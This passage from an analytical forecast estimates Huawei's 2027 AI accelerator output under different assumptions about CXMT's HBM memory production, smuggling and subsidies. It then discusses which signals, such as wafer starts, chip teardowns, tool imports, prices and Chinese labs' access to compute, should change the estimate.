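The three columns are not equally likely, and technical progress, enforcement and subsidies need not move together, so each gets its own weights, which are judgements. CXMT has a 25% chance of delivering HBM on time with better yields, a 50% chance of being six months late and a 25% chance of being a year late. For smuggling, none gets 30%, the central figure 50% and the high figure 20%. The high figure's weight reflects how thinly the American government enforces its rules. According to Legis1, Kessler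 told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement unit was overburdened, and he asked for $215 million more for his agency. For chips with slower memory, which depend most on what the state will pay for, the low figure gets 20%, the central one 55% and the high one 25%.

Treating these as independent gives a median of 1.4 million accelerators and an 80% range of 1.0–2.1 million, or 0.5–1.1 million H100-equivalents. They are not really independent. If Chinese HBM falls short, Huawei will have more reason to smuggle in foreign HBM or design around the shortfall, which makes the lowest totals less likely. But earlier forecasters were wrong by factors of four or more because they left things out, so 0.4–1.4 million H100-equivalents is a safer range to publish.

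This estimate covers only Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that the company accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, so the national figure would be around 0.9 million H100-equivalents before imports. The July hearing brought the first official confirmation that Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so 350,000 of them would add half as much computing power as the central estimate of Huawei's output. A US licensing decision could affect how much compute Chinese firms can use more than anything SMIC does in 2027.

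### Compared with the two simpler forecasts

A forecaster who assumes hard budgets would expect CXMT to make no HBM if its yield is about 25%, because ordinary memory has been more profitable. The same forecaster would still expect Huawei to sell the 950PR at a profit and build some chips with smuggled memory. Someone who assumes that money can buy everything would count only the logic dies and assume there will be enough memory for them.

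| 2027 forecast for Huawei | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard budgets | 0.9 million (0.5–1.2 million) | 0.45 million (0.25–0.6 million) |
| Physical inputs, losses covered | 1.4 million (0.7–2.8 million) | 0.7 million (0.4–1.4 million) |
| Unlimited money | 5.5 million (1.4–16 million) | 2.8 million (0.7–8 million) |

Assuming hard budgets lowers the central forecast for 2027 by about a third, while assuming unlimited money quadruples it, so ignoring the memory shortage is the worse mistake. Budget assumptions matter more over a longer period, because there is time to spend money on new memory factories. On Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A forecaster who expected CXMT to avoid unprofitable HBM would miss most of that growth.

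Even the hard-budget forecast may be too low, because scarcity has made HBM so valuable in China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who put the price at "about $4,000". If that buys one stack, a wafer with 13 working stacks is worth $52,000. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) puts CXMT's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.8 billion. CXMT processed perhaps 950,000 wafers that quarter, so each brought in less than $20,000 on average. CXMT could not charge a smuggler's price for large volumes, and stacking adds costs. But even at half that price, HBM might be profitable without any subsidy, and export controls would then be causing the production that forecasters attribute to the soft budget.

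### What should change the estimate

HBM wafer starts matter most. An extra 10,000 wafer starts a month at CXMT for a year would give Huawei about 220,000 more accelerators, or 110,000 H100-equivalents, beginning five months later. CXMT's overall results are a poor guide to its HBM wafer starts. The company told investors in November that its yields and the use of its three factories were improving, but nearly all its revenue comes from ordinary memory. It has also signed long-term supply agreements with several large customers. If those cover ordinary memory, they will make it harder to move wafers to HBM.

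A teardown of the Ascend 950DT would show who made its memory. Chinese-made stacks should make forecasters think it more likely that CXMT is on time, while Korean ones would mean that Huawei still depends on smuggling. One chip is no evidence of volume, though, so the forecast should move further if several chips bought months apart all contain Chinese memory. Plans and designs deserve less weight, so Huawei's forthcoming HBM design, which TechNode reported in November, should barely change a forecast for 2027.

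News about SMIC's die yield will probably get more attention than it deserves. In the central case, SMIC could lose three-quarters of the wafers it makes for Huawei's AI chips before the supply of logic dies limited production. Better packaging would help immediately, since raising the share of working packages from 80% to 90% would increase total output by an eighth.

Imports and servicing of chipmaking tools mainly affect forecasts for later years. McGuire (2025) told Congress that controls on this equipment were the United States' most decisive leverage in its technology competition with China. Chinese customs data offer an early signal of changes in supply. Imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, as Chinese firms bought ahead of new Dutch and Japanese rules. But CSIS notes that the data leave out components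 and spare parts, which a factory cut off from new machines would need most. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing its machines in China, a forecaster should cut the estimates for 2029 and 2030 sharply and the one for 2027 only a little.

Prices are harder to interpret, because they rise both when supply falls and when demand grows. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) links the increases of September 2026 to the cost of HBM. But the price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, has also risen by about a third this year, so HBM costs can't explain everything. Stan reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. This is more telling than the price increases, because a company would hardly do that unless it had logic dies waiting for memory. If Huawei stopped asking while prices stayed high, the shortage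 might have moved from HBM to the logic dies SMIC makes.

The high price of HBM also affects estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI converted suspicious distributors' extra revenue into memory at $15 a gigabyte. If a 24-gigabyte stack costs $4,000, the price is $167 a gigabyte, and the same revenue represents about 9% as much memory.

Shortages at Chinese AI laboratories show how much they still depend on foreign chips. Moonshot, one of the leading developers, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If computing power alone set Moonshot's pace, doubling the gap would mean that about half of its compute is abroad and that it does not expect Chinese chips to replace it quickly.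 The same sources say its rival Z.AI has missed a November release date and may not release until 2027. Part of that delay is due to American companies making it harder to train other models on their models' answers.

These reports should lower a forecast of the compute that Chinese laboratories can use in 2027, but not a forecast of Huawei's chip output. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so the effect may not show before spring. Rental prices could give an earlier sign. The price of an hour on an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, The Business Times reports, while Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and still releases its next model on time, a forecaster should suspect either that Huawei's chips are more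 useful for training than expected or that laboratories are getting around the new rule.
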